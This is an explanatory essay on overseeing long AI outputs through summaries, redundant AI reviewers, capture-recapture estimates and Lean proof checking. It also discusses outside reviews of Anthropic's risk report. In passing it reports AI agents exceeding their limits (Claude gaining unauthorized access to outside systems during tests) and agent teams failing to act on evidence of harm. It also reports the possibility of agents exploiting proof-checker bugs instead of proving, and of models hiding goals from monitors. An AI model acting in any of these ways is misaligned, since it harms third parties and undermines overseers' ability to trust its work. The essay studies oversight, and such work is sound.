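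*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a more sophisticated method of this kind, which lets error rates vary with the text and with features of each checker's output. The method still assumes that the remaining errors are independent, which the paper describes as its main limitation. The paper recommends using true labels where people can collect them and where independence is doubtful. Comparing checkers therefore avoids full review by relying on an assumption that only full review could confirm.

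### When delegation pays

People managed to delegate checking long before AI, usually without measuring what share of problems the checker caught. In *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, Douglas Diamond (1984) asks why savers lend through a bank instead of directly to companies, even though they then have to worry about the bank. In his model, the bank monitors companies for its depositors, much as the summarizer checks audits for the loan officer.

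A company borrows from *m* lenders, and only the company knows how well its project went. Each lender could pay a cost *K* to find out, for a total of mK. They could also skip the monitoring and penalize the company whenever it pays too little, which has an expected cost *S* because honest companies are sometimes unlucky. Or they could have one bank do the monitoring. That costs *K* once, plus a *delegation cost*, *D*, for giving the bank a reason to monitor properly and pass on the money. Delegation pays when:

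K + D < min(mK, S)

If 50 lenders each spent ten hours checking the same company, they would spend 500 hours in total. A single monitor would spend ten, so delegation would be better than separate checking as long as *D* was worth less than 490 hours. Diamond's main result is that *D* becomes very small when the bank makes many independent loans.

The bank promises its depositors a fixed payment and suffers a penalty if it fails to pay. Suppose each loan has a 10 percent chance of failing, and an honest bank can keep its promise if no more than 15 percent of its loans fail. With 100 independent loans, it breaks the promise about 4 percent of the time. With 1,000, it does so less than one time in a million. An honest bank then has almost no reason to fear the penalty, and a broken promise is strong evidence that the bank did its job badly, so the depositors never need to examine a loan.

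A company that sells audit summaries could similarly promise to compensate its customers if more than a certain share of clean summaries turned out to belong to faulty audits. With thousands of independent audits, a competent seller could accept those terms at little risk, and the customers wouldn't need to know how the summarizer works. The seller would also have a strong reason to run its own tests with planted errors and keep those tests up to date.

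This arrangement works only if missed errors come to light, as many do when borrowers default, and if someone can bear the loss. An AI model can't pay compensation, so the company that supplies or operates it has to be accountable.

The misses must also be mostly independent, and a single summarizer can easily violate this condition. If it misreads a certain type of loan contract, it will misread that type in every audit, for every bank that uses it. In the lending example, if all the loans failed together 10 percent of the time, the bank would break its promise 10 percent of the time, whether it had made 100 loans or a million. Diamond's bank can hedge a shared risk that everyone can observe, such as a change in interest rates, but nobody can write a contract to hedge a blind spot they don't know about.

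### Research where errors may never surface

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a case where neither testing nor accountability works well. In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues point out that mistakes in safety research on advanced AI may not be discovered in time, because a falsely reassuring assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system first. Compensation after such a deployment would be of little use.

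Planted errors are also harder to make in the research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. A reader can tell whether passage 640 is wrong by checking the loan contract, but much of this research consists of judgements with no agreed standard, such as how well results from a small model apply to a larger one. If experts are systematically wrong about such a question, they can't plant the errors that matter most, because they wouldn't recognize them as errors.

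The paper argues that because developers train research agents partly on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be those that people overlook. This resembles the bank's audit system, which fixes whatever the summarizer flags, except that here people do the flagging. Other errors may escape because a person wouldn't think to look for them. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers were looking for.

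These arguments are mostly theoretical, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current models are fairly easy to catch. But if they are right about the direction of the effect, human reviewers' approval will become weaker evidence as training continues, even if the reviewers stay as careful as before.

Many studies may also share the same errors. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which ten studies each provide evidence that a new AI agent isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose the chance of such a hidden goal is 50 percent before anyone reads the studies, and each study halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, making all ten studies uninformative, it falls only to about 5 percent, which is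 50 times higher. A summarizer could describe every study perfectly and still leave the reader with the 0.1 percent figure.

An AI agent could simplify the problem by picking out a few key papers for people to study. Bowkis and colleagues note that people would then have fewer results to combine but would have to trust the agent's choice of papers. The loan officer makes the same trade by relying on a summary.

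They suggest a more ambitious version as a topic for research. An agent would regularly produce a small set of new studies that capture what a large body of research has established. The set would be scored by how well a second agent could use it to predict the conclusions of the original research. People would have far less to check, and the score wouldn't depend on their opinion of the studies. But the score measures agreement with the original conclusions. If all the original papers relied on the same false theory, a set that reproduced their conclusions would score well, so the method could make research easier to review without making it more likely to be true.

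The paper also proposes exercises in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This is a better test than planting random errors because it targets those the review process is worst at catching. Another suggestion is to use finished research whose results are too recent to be in a model's training data, so that only the researchers have the answer. The errors in this research would be natural, but the test would cover only those that somebody eventually noticed.

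### What outside reviewers saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a practical example of oversight through summaries. It argues that misalignment in Anthropic's models (a tendency to act against their developer's intentions) poses a low risk of catastrophe. The report condenses a large amount of internal evidence, including tests of the automated systems that monitor how staff use Claude. It also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. A member of the public who reads it is in much the same position as the loan officer.

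Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the report's conclusion is weak evidence that the risk is low, just as a summary that mentions no problems is weak evidence when the summarizer has a low catch rate.

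The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version withheld. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good security reasons for withholding such details, but someone who read only the public version would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring and could not have known this from the text.

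Jurkovic and colleagues were also working from a summary, since they based their review solely on the internal report. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their work shows that a second reader with a fuller summary can correct an impression left by a shorter one, but it can't show how well the fuller summary reflected the underlying evidence.

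METR had much better access when it later reviewed a different part of the report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The two reviews covered different questions, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the extra access mattered.

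Unlike these reviewers, financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with established standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to escape human control. She therefore considers talk of auditing and verification premature. She wants the evidence to be more open, since researchers can't develop standards if they have to rely on private judgement.

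Outside oversight can help even before the outsider reads anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases where Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts where Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident.

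Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Covering so much more material was an improvement, and finding the known incidents again was a sensible test. But by the reasoning behind the rule of three, catching four out of four rules out only miss rates above about 53 percent. The test was also weaker than one using four unfamiliar incidents would have been, because Anthropic knew about these four before it began the wider search.

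## Do several AI summarizers catch what one misses?

A summarizer with a catch rate of 70 percent misses three in ten decisive errors, even if the bank has measured that rate carefully. But AI summaries are cheap, so the bank could have several summarizers read the same audit, and the loan officer could check anything that one of them flags.

Suppose each of *k* summarizers has a catch rate of *s* and their misses are independent. The chance that all of them miss a decisive error is:

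(1 − s)ᵏ

Three summarizers that each catch 70 percent of errors would together miss only 2.7 percent, and six would miss fewer than one in 1,000. Suppose the bank's software merges the three problem lists into one summary, which still takes half an hour to read. If each summarizer raises a false alarm on one sound report in ten, the officer spends about 87 hours on 100 reports, up from 66 with one summarizer, but only about one report in 370 gets through with an undetected error. Reading every report in full would take 1,000 hours and let two in 100 through with undetected errors.

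Redundancy would make a clean summary mostly trustworthy only if the summarizers' misses were independent, as this arithmetic assumes. There are good reasons to doubt that they are. Some errors are harder to find than others, and AI developers train their models on similar data with similar methods.

### When the misses overlap

For two checkers, there is an exact formula for the effect of correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to study pairs of AI models that accept the same false claim, and it applies equally to two summarizers that miss the same error. If their miss rates are μ₁ and μ₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss is:

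μ₁μ₂ + ρ√(μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂(1 − μ₂))

The first term is the chance that both miss by coincidence, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With two summarizers that each miss 30 percent, the first term is 9 percent. A correlation of 0.26 raises the total to about 14.5 percent, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 30 percent, so the second summarizer adds nothing.

With more than two summarizers, how many errors they catch together depends on why their misses overlap. In a simple case, no summarizer can detect one particular tenth of the decisive errors, and each independently catches seven ninths of the rest. Each still catches 70 percent of all decisive errors, and the correlation between any two summarizers' misses is about 0.26.

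| Summarizers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if one error in ten is invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 10.0% |

The second summarizer lowers the miss rate a lot in both columns. In the right-hand column, later ones add almost nothing because the miss rate can't fall below 10 percent. Even so, three summarizers with this blind spot would miss fewer decisive errors than the loan officer, who misses 20 percent of them when reading in full.

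### Eleven reviewers, 100 planted errors

Litvak tested nine general-purpose models, in various settings, and two commercial review tools on ten papers with 100 planted errors in total. The best system caught 71 errors, and all eleven together caught 93. Pooling their results therefore cut the number of missed errors from 29 to seven.

That is a large gain, but far smaller than it would be if the systems missed errors independently. Multiplying the eleven miss rates, which range from 29 percent for the best system to 70 percent for the worst, gives an expected 0.02 errors missed by all of them, or about a 2 percent chance of even one, but there were seven.

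Some of the eleven systems were the same model with different settings, so we shouldn't expect them to be fully independent. But the result is similar with only the best system from each of the five suppliers. If those five were independent, we would expect about two errors to be missed by all of them. They must have missed at least seven, because all eleven systems missed those seven.

All seven were omissions that Litvak had created by deleting text. In one paper, he removed the statements about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and whether they had reported every measure and exclusion. A careful reviewer would ask about both, since researchers who leave them out may have picked the results they liked, but none of the systems flagged that they were missing. A bank whose main worry is an undisclosed debt could therefore buy ten more summarizers and get little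 protection.

Pooling also creates more work. The eleven systems produced 3,641 comments on the ten papers, before anyone merged duplicates. That is about 364 per paper, and 39 for every planted error caught. At two minutes per comment, reviewing them would take about 12 hours per paper, longer than the loan officer needs to read an entire audit. Nobody knows how many of the comments were right, because Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

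Filtering the comments would again risk losing an important one. If a filter kept 80 percent of the planted errors that the systems had caught, the catch rate would fall from 93 to about 74 percent, hardly better than the 71 percent caught by the best single system. The bank would do better to remove only duplicates and show the officer every distinct warning, although that is practical only if the summarizers raise few false alarms.

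### A second look by the same model

The simplest form of redundancy is to run the same summarizer again. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper and reports that the repeats found no additional errors, though he didn't explore settings that would vary the output more.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces in Korean, including computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model caught 42.7 percent of the 150 errors between them. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7 percent.

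Adding a different model may have helped because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because it had different blind spots. In one round of reviews, GPT-5.4 alone caught 64 errors, the same number as the two Claude reviews caught together. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair caught 82, a difference small enough to be chance.

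The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair. Song's software matched reviews to errors partly by comparing keywords with a description in Korean. Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English in the round that produced these figures, so the software could have failed to credit some of the errors it found.

Even so, the two models found noticeably different errors. Claude caught 56 and GPT-5.4 caught 64, but only 35 were the same. GPT-5.4 caught 31 percent of the errors that Claude missed, which makes it a useful second check. That is less than the 43 percent it caught overall, as we would expect if the errors that one model misses are harder than average.

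How the second review is set up also matters. When Claude reviewed its work again in the same session, it caught 22.7 percent of errors per review, compared with 27.1 percent in a fresh session, and a smaller share of its findings matched a planted error. Song also mentions an earlier pilot in which later reviewers could see earlier conclusions and merely confirmed them. He doesn't rely on that result, but it is a reason to hide each summarizer's findings from the others until all have finished.

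Small tests can easily exaggerate the value of a second look. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, withdrew its conclusion that looking twice catches twice as much. The whole gain came from a single case. Two sets of first looks with the same design also caught 15 and 20 of 24 planted defects, so chance alone could produce a sizeable difference. A bank that tests a second summarizer on a couple of dozen audits could easily be misled the same way.

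### Nine votes worth about two

The bank might let a panel of summarizers vote on whether an audit is sound instead of following up every warning. This would reduce false alarms. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information such a panel provides.

Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of models' mistakes, took the average, φ, and used a standard formula from survey statistics to find the effective number of independent votes:

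k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 independent votes. The first five already provide about 2.0. Since the formula can never exceed 1/φ, even an unlimited number of such judges would provide only about 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the best single judge clearly beat the panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes more correlated.

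The cases most relevant to the bank are those where all nine judges agreed, because they resemble an audit that every summarizer clears. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs of sentences and wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If the judges had erred independently, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent.

There are two reasons not to apply Kohli's result too directly. First, the task was labeling pairs of sentences, which is different from searching a long document for an error, and the "right" label was sometimes just the most popular opinion. Second, voting is a poor way to use several summarizers. If only one of nine notices the mistake in passage 640, a majority vote clears the audit, but an officer who follows up every warning catches it. Litvak's pooled systems did much better than the best single one because he counted an error as caught if any of them had found it.

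The effective number of votes also doesn't give the chance that every summarizer misses an error. If each summarizer misses 30 percent of errors, 2.18 independent ones would together miss about 7 percent. But if one error in seven were invisible to all nine summarizers, they would have the same average correlation and together miss at least 14 percent.

### Do better models share more errors?

Evidence suggests that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so correlated misses may not be a temporary problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. More accurate models agreed on more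 of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with 130 models. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. After adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. So the bank can't avoid this kind of favouritism just by buying its audit system and its summarizer from different companies.

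These two papers mostly tested models on questions with a few fixed answers, and today's models are much more capable, so it's unclear how strongly the trend applies to finding errors in long documents. A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean more shared misses, because better models miss less. Suppose two weak summarizers each miss half of all errors, with a correlation of 0.2. By the formula for two checkers, both miss the same 30 percent of errors. If two strong summarizers each miss 20 percent, with a correlation of 0.6, both miss the same 13.6 percent.

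Gorbett and colleagues found that accuracy mattered more than variety when they tested 15 models from five families on claims with known answers. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so the bank would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the two models.

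The paper also offers a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It gives each model a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. If two models accept both, they must share a mistake. The bank could ask its summarizers whether the loan contract puts the debts above $10 million, and separately whether it puts them at $10 million or less. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in their direct answers. The rest were consistent mistakes, which no test for contradictions can expose. For example, it would miss the error if two summarizers both consistently put the debts at $4 million.

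### Estimating how many errors nobody found

The overlap between the errors two reviewers find can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later count how many in a second catch are marked. In 1975, the mathematician George Pólya suggested the same calculation for two proofreaders, as Klazar (2025) explains in *Cardinalities in proofreading*.

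Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a report, another finds 10, and six of them are the same. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a catch rate of about half. If the second reviewer's 10 errors are half of the total, there are 20 in all. In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* errors and share *c*, the estimate is:

total ≈ ab / c

Together the two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain.

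This estimate, like the earlier comparison of two checkers, fails if both reviewers share a blind spot. If the report contained another 10 errors that neither could see, their findings would be the same, but 14 errors would remain instead of four. The estimate is also too low if some errors are easier to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap between their findings.

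Song's data can be used to check the formula because the number of planted errors is known. Claude caught 56, GPT-5.4 caught 64 and they shared 35, which gives an estimate of about 102 errors in total. The two models had found 85 different errors, so a reviewer would have concluded that about 17 remained. The actual number remaining was 65, out of 150 planted errors.

Software engineers had the same problem with human reviewers. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) compared several versions of the method using real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommended a version that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture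 in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found that the method underestimated the remaining faults, and they improved its estimates with a correction based on past experience. The bank could calculate a similar correction from planted errors, but it would be reliable only if the real errors overlapped in the same way as the planted ones.

The method can work when the sources differ enough. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used it to count actions by AI agents that were missing from logs. In his test system, the components that pass on log records kept failing. Combining the logs with a record of the system's final state gave a range that included the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (he excluded another 23 for data problems). Using only two logs that failed in the same outages, the range included the true number in 10 of the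 277. In separate simulations, a fairly small dependence between what the logs lost and what the final state could show ruined the estimate but barely widened the range.

Two summarizers built on similar models would probably tend to fail together, as the two logs did. The bank would get a better estimate by comparing a summarizer's findings with a different kind of source, such as a list of errors that borrowers later reported.

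Capture-recapture is also little help to an officer when both summarizers report no errors, because the formula then gives zero divided by zero. Even when it gives an estimate, such as four remaining errors, the officer can't tell whether any of them is decisive. The method is more useful for comparing batches of audits, or for deciding that a report with many undiscovered errors needs a full read.

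### Why a team is not a set of independent checks

So far we have assumed that every summarizer reads the whole audit separately. If the bank instead gives each of three summarizers a third of the passages, they may read more thoroughly, but each passage still has only one reader. And if passage 640 conflicts with a passage in another summarizer's share, there may be no summarizer responsible for catching the conflict.

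*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to checking when AI agents divide up a job. In one task, agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping costs low, but it couldn't do both. Sometimes a single agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model.

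With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about five for two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system and discover that it was missing sick patients. When they found the problem, they were also less likely to try to fix it.

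Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much of the gap this behaviour explains. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After accounting for whether any agent tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about four points and was no longer statistically significant.

Adding reviewers who had to approve each programmer's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. It worked much better to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and the agents' checking explained them less clearly. The researchers tested only Claude models, and the agents were building software rather than reviewing it.

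The result may seem to conflict with the review jobs in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity*, where agents caught more defects when they handed parts of the reading to subagents. The difference may be that one lead agent in those jobs was still responsible for the whole brief. If so, a bank that divides up an audit should also have one summarizer check the complete report against its sources.

Agents can also fail to act on evidence they already have. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the study covered only failed runs, it doesn't show how often teams use such evidence successfully. But the figures suggest that many teams needed someone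 to act on the evidence in the record more than they needed another agent to look for errors.

### How much is a second summarizer worth?

The value of a second summarizer depends on what share of the first one's misses it catches, which can be much lower than its overall catch rate. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 caught 31 percent of the errors that Claude missed. If the bank's second summarizer did the same, the combined catch rate would rise from 70 to about 79 percent, almost exactly the rate the loan officer achieves by reading in full. If the two summarizers' misses were independent, the combined rate would be 91 percent.

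If both summarizers raise false alarms independently on 10 percent of sound reports, the chance that a report cleared by both is faulty would be 2.8 percent. It would be 3.6 percent with one summarizer, and 1.2 percent with two whose misses were independent. So the second summarizer lowers the risk, but only by about a third as much as it would if the misses were independent.

A second summarizer may still be worth adding. Litvak paid about 30 cents per paper for his best system, so the main burden is the officer's time. The second summarizer would add about ten hours of investigation per 100 reports and stop about one more faulty report. That is clearly worthwhile if an undetected error takes hundreds of hours to fix. A third or fourth summarizer would probably add nearly as many false alarms as the second but catch fewer new errors, so the bank should stop adding them when the extra errors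 caught no longer justify the extra work.

The bank can measure this with the planted errors it already uses to test its first summarizer. If the first misses 90 of 300, the bank should test the second on those 90. If the second catches 28, it catches about 31 percent of the first one's misses, give or take ten points. The bank should also sort the errors that both miss by type. If most are omissions, as in Litvak's test, another summarizer of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the bank would do better to require the audit to state the facts that a dishonest or careless author might leave out.

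## Can computer-checked proofs replace trust in a summary?

A bank that adds more summarizers still relies on readers that can overlook an error. In some fields, authors can avoid this by writing their work so that a small program can check every step. Mathematicians do this with *proof assistants* such as Lean, a programming language for writing computer-checked proofs. If step 640 of a proof is wrong, the program rejects the proof until the author fixes that step, so no reader has to find the error.

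### How a proof checker works

In Lean, the *formal statement* expresses a theorem in precise code, and the *proof* is code meant to establish it. A person or an AI system can find the proof by any method, including trial and error. Lean then expands the proof into a *proof term*, an expression that contains the whole argument, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that term.

Proof terms work like functions. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B, so an author using it has to supply a proof of A. The kernel works out what each piece of the term proves and checks that it matches what the next piece requires. If a step requires a number to be positive but the author has shown only that it isn't negative, the kernel rejects the proof. An AI reader can miss a gap like this, as the model that approved a faulty proof did.

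Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a proof term to a certificate in cryptography, which one party produces and another can check efficiently. The process that finds the proof can be untrustworthy as long as the checker is sound. This is useful for AI-written work because the reviewer doesn't need to know how reliable or honest the author is.

Lean also makes skipped steps easy to find. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing argument, and the file will still compile. But Lean treats the gap as an *axiom*, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. As *Introduction to Lean* explains, one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so the gap appears there. When a summarizer skips a passage, the summary may not show it.

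### Seventeen million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. At five seconds a line, one person would need almost 12 working years to read the code.

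The next day, people who work on Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check that finished the same day. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on.

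Mathematicians don't yet have a complete, readable explanation of the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with AI help, but it is a draft that relies on 13 unproved statements. So mathematicians know that the proof is sound without knowing how all of it works, which is the reverse of the loan officer's position after reading a summary.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. The kernel would have rejected a proof with a necessary step missing, so readers don't have to worry about what was left out, as a bank would with an audit shortened that much. Rubinstein confirmed that the short version proves the same five theorems, which cover the original hypothesis and a generalization. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

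### What people still had to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement. It can't confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. People therefore still had to check three things:

- that the formal statement, and the definitions behind it, mean what mathematicians intend;
- that the proof relies only on standard axioms;
- that the checker itself is sound.

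In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how a statement can be wrong. His example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, with the claim that if *n* is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But the code allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ equals 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, even though it is false and so can't be proved.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose a mistake in the formal statement limited Fermat's Last Theorem to exponents divisible by four. The kernel would accept a proof of that version, which is far easier and goes back to Fermat. Anyone who didn't read the statement would think the full theorem had been checked.

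People wrote a short formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before any proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. The statement says that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is one half. It mentions 1, where the zeta function has no value, because Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere and Mathlib therefore assigns one. A reader needs to know such conventions to judge the statement. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard to derive from faulty definitions.

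The Lean and Mathlib communities then had to confirm that Alpöge's code proved this statement and not a similar-looking one. They put the statement in a file that imported only Mathlib and compared it with his theorem using two tools. According to documentation on Ecosyste.ms, one of them, Comparator, guarantees that the statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Among other conditions for this guarantee, the user must not have compiled the proof beforehand, because that could have altered the file containing the trusted statement. Rubinstein found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which are the axiom of choice and two rules about when things count as equal.

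The third check is harder than it sounds because Lean's kernel has had bugs that could let it accept false proofs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in the kernel. An agent could in principle exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026) considers this fear theoretical so far in *Riemann con leche*, since he hasn't seen an agent try it without being explicitly asked.

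Lean now comes with four extra kernels, so people can check the same proof several times. Redundancy should work better here than it does for summarizers, because programmers who separately implement the same precise rules are unlikely to make the same mistake. However, a flaw in the rules themselves would affect every kernel.

One of the extra kernels, con-leche, addresses that risk too. It comes with a proof that anything it accepts is consistent with standard set theory, assuming that set theory is itself consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which is somewhat circular. Con-leche could also accept a false proof because of a bug in the compiler or runtime used to build it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, and the resulting kernel, con-ron, is very unlikely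 to share such a bug. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past con-leche, con-ron, the official kernel and several other checkers.

### Which part of the argument fails

The first premise of the argument against relying on summaries is that any passage of a long output may contain a decisive error. This premise fails for a checked proof. The kernel would have rejected the proof if any step in its 17 million lines had been faulty, so the reviewer doesn't depend on a summarizer to find and report such a step.

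A sound kernel catches every error in a proof's reasoning, but the problem remains for errors in what the statement means, because the kernel accepts any valid proof, even if it proves the wrong statement.

Suppose that of 100 long proofs, nine have a decisive error in the reasoning and one has a decisive error in the statement. The kernel rejects the nine and accepts the other 91, so an accepted proof has a 1.1 percent chance of containing a decisive error. If an expert then reads every statement and catches 80 percent of the errors in them, that chance falls to about 0.2 percent. The expert might have to read only about a page per proof, however long the proofs are.

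This works well only if the statement and its definitions are short. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the *sporadic groups*, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. A successful proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but weaker evidence against those that would make it easier to prove.

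A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib provides. A reviewer who accepts an AI's account of those lines is again trusting the summarizer. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Building large collections of definitions that nobody has checked seems like one way to cause such damage.

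### Did the withdrawn manuscripts have checkable proofs?

About 45 percent of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came with Lean code. The three that OpenAI withdrew had none, according to Xena. OpenAI had warned readers that some results without formal proofs might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

The withdrawals are weak statistical evidence that Lean code prevents errors. All three go back to one sign error, as Retraction Watch reported, and an error placed at random would have had a 55 percent chance of being in a manuscript without code. The better reason to expect protection is that the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign if someone had tried to formalize the faulty argument in full.

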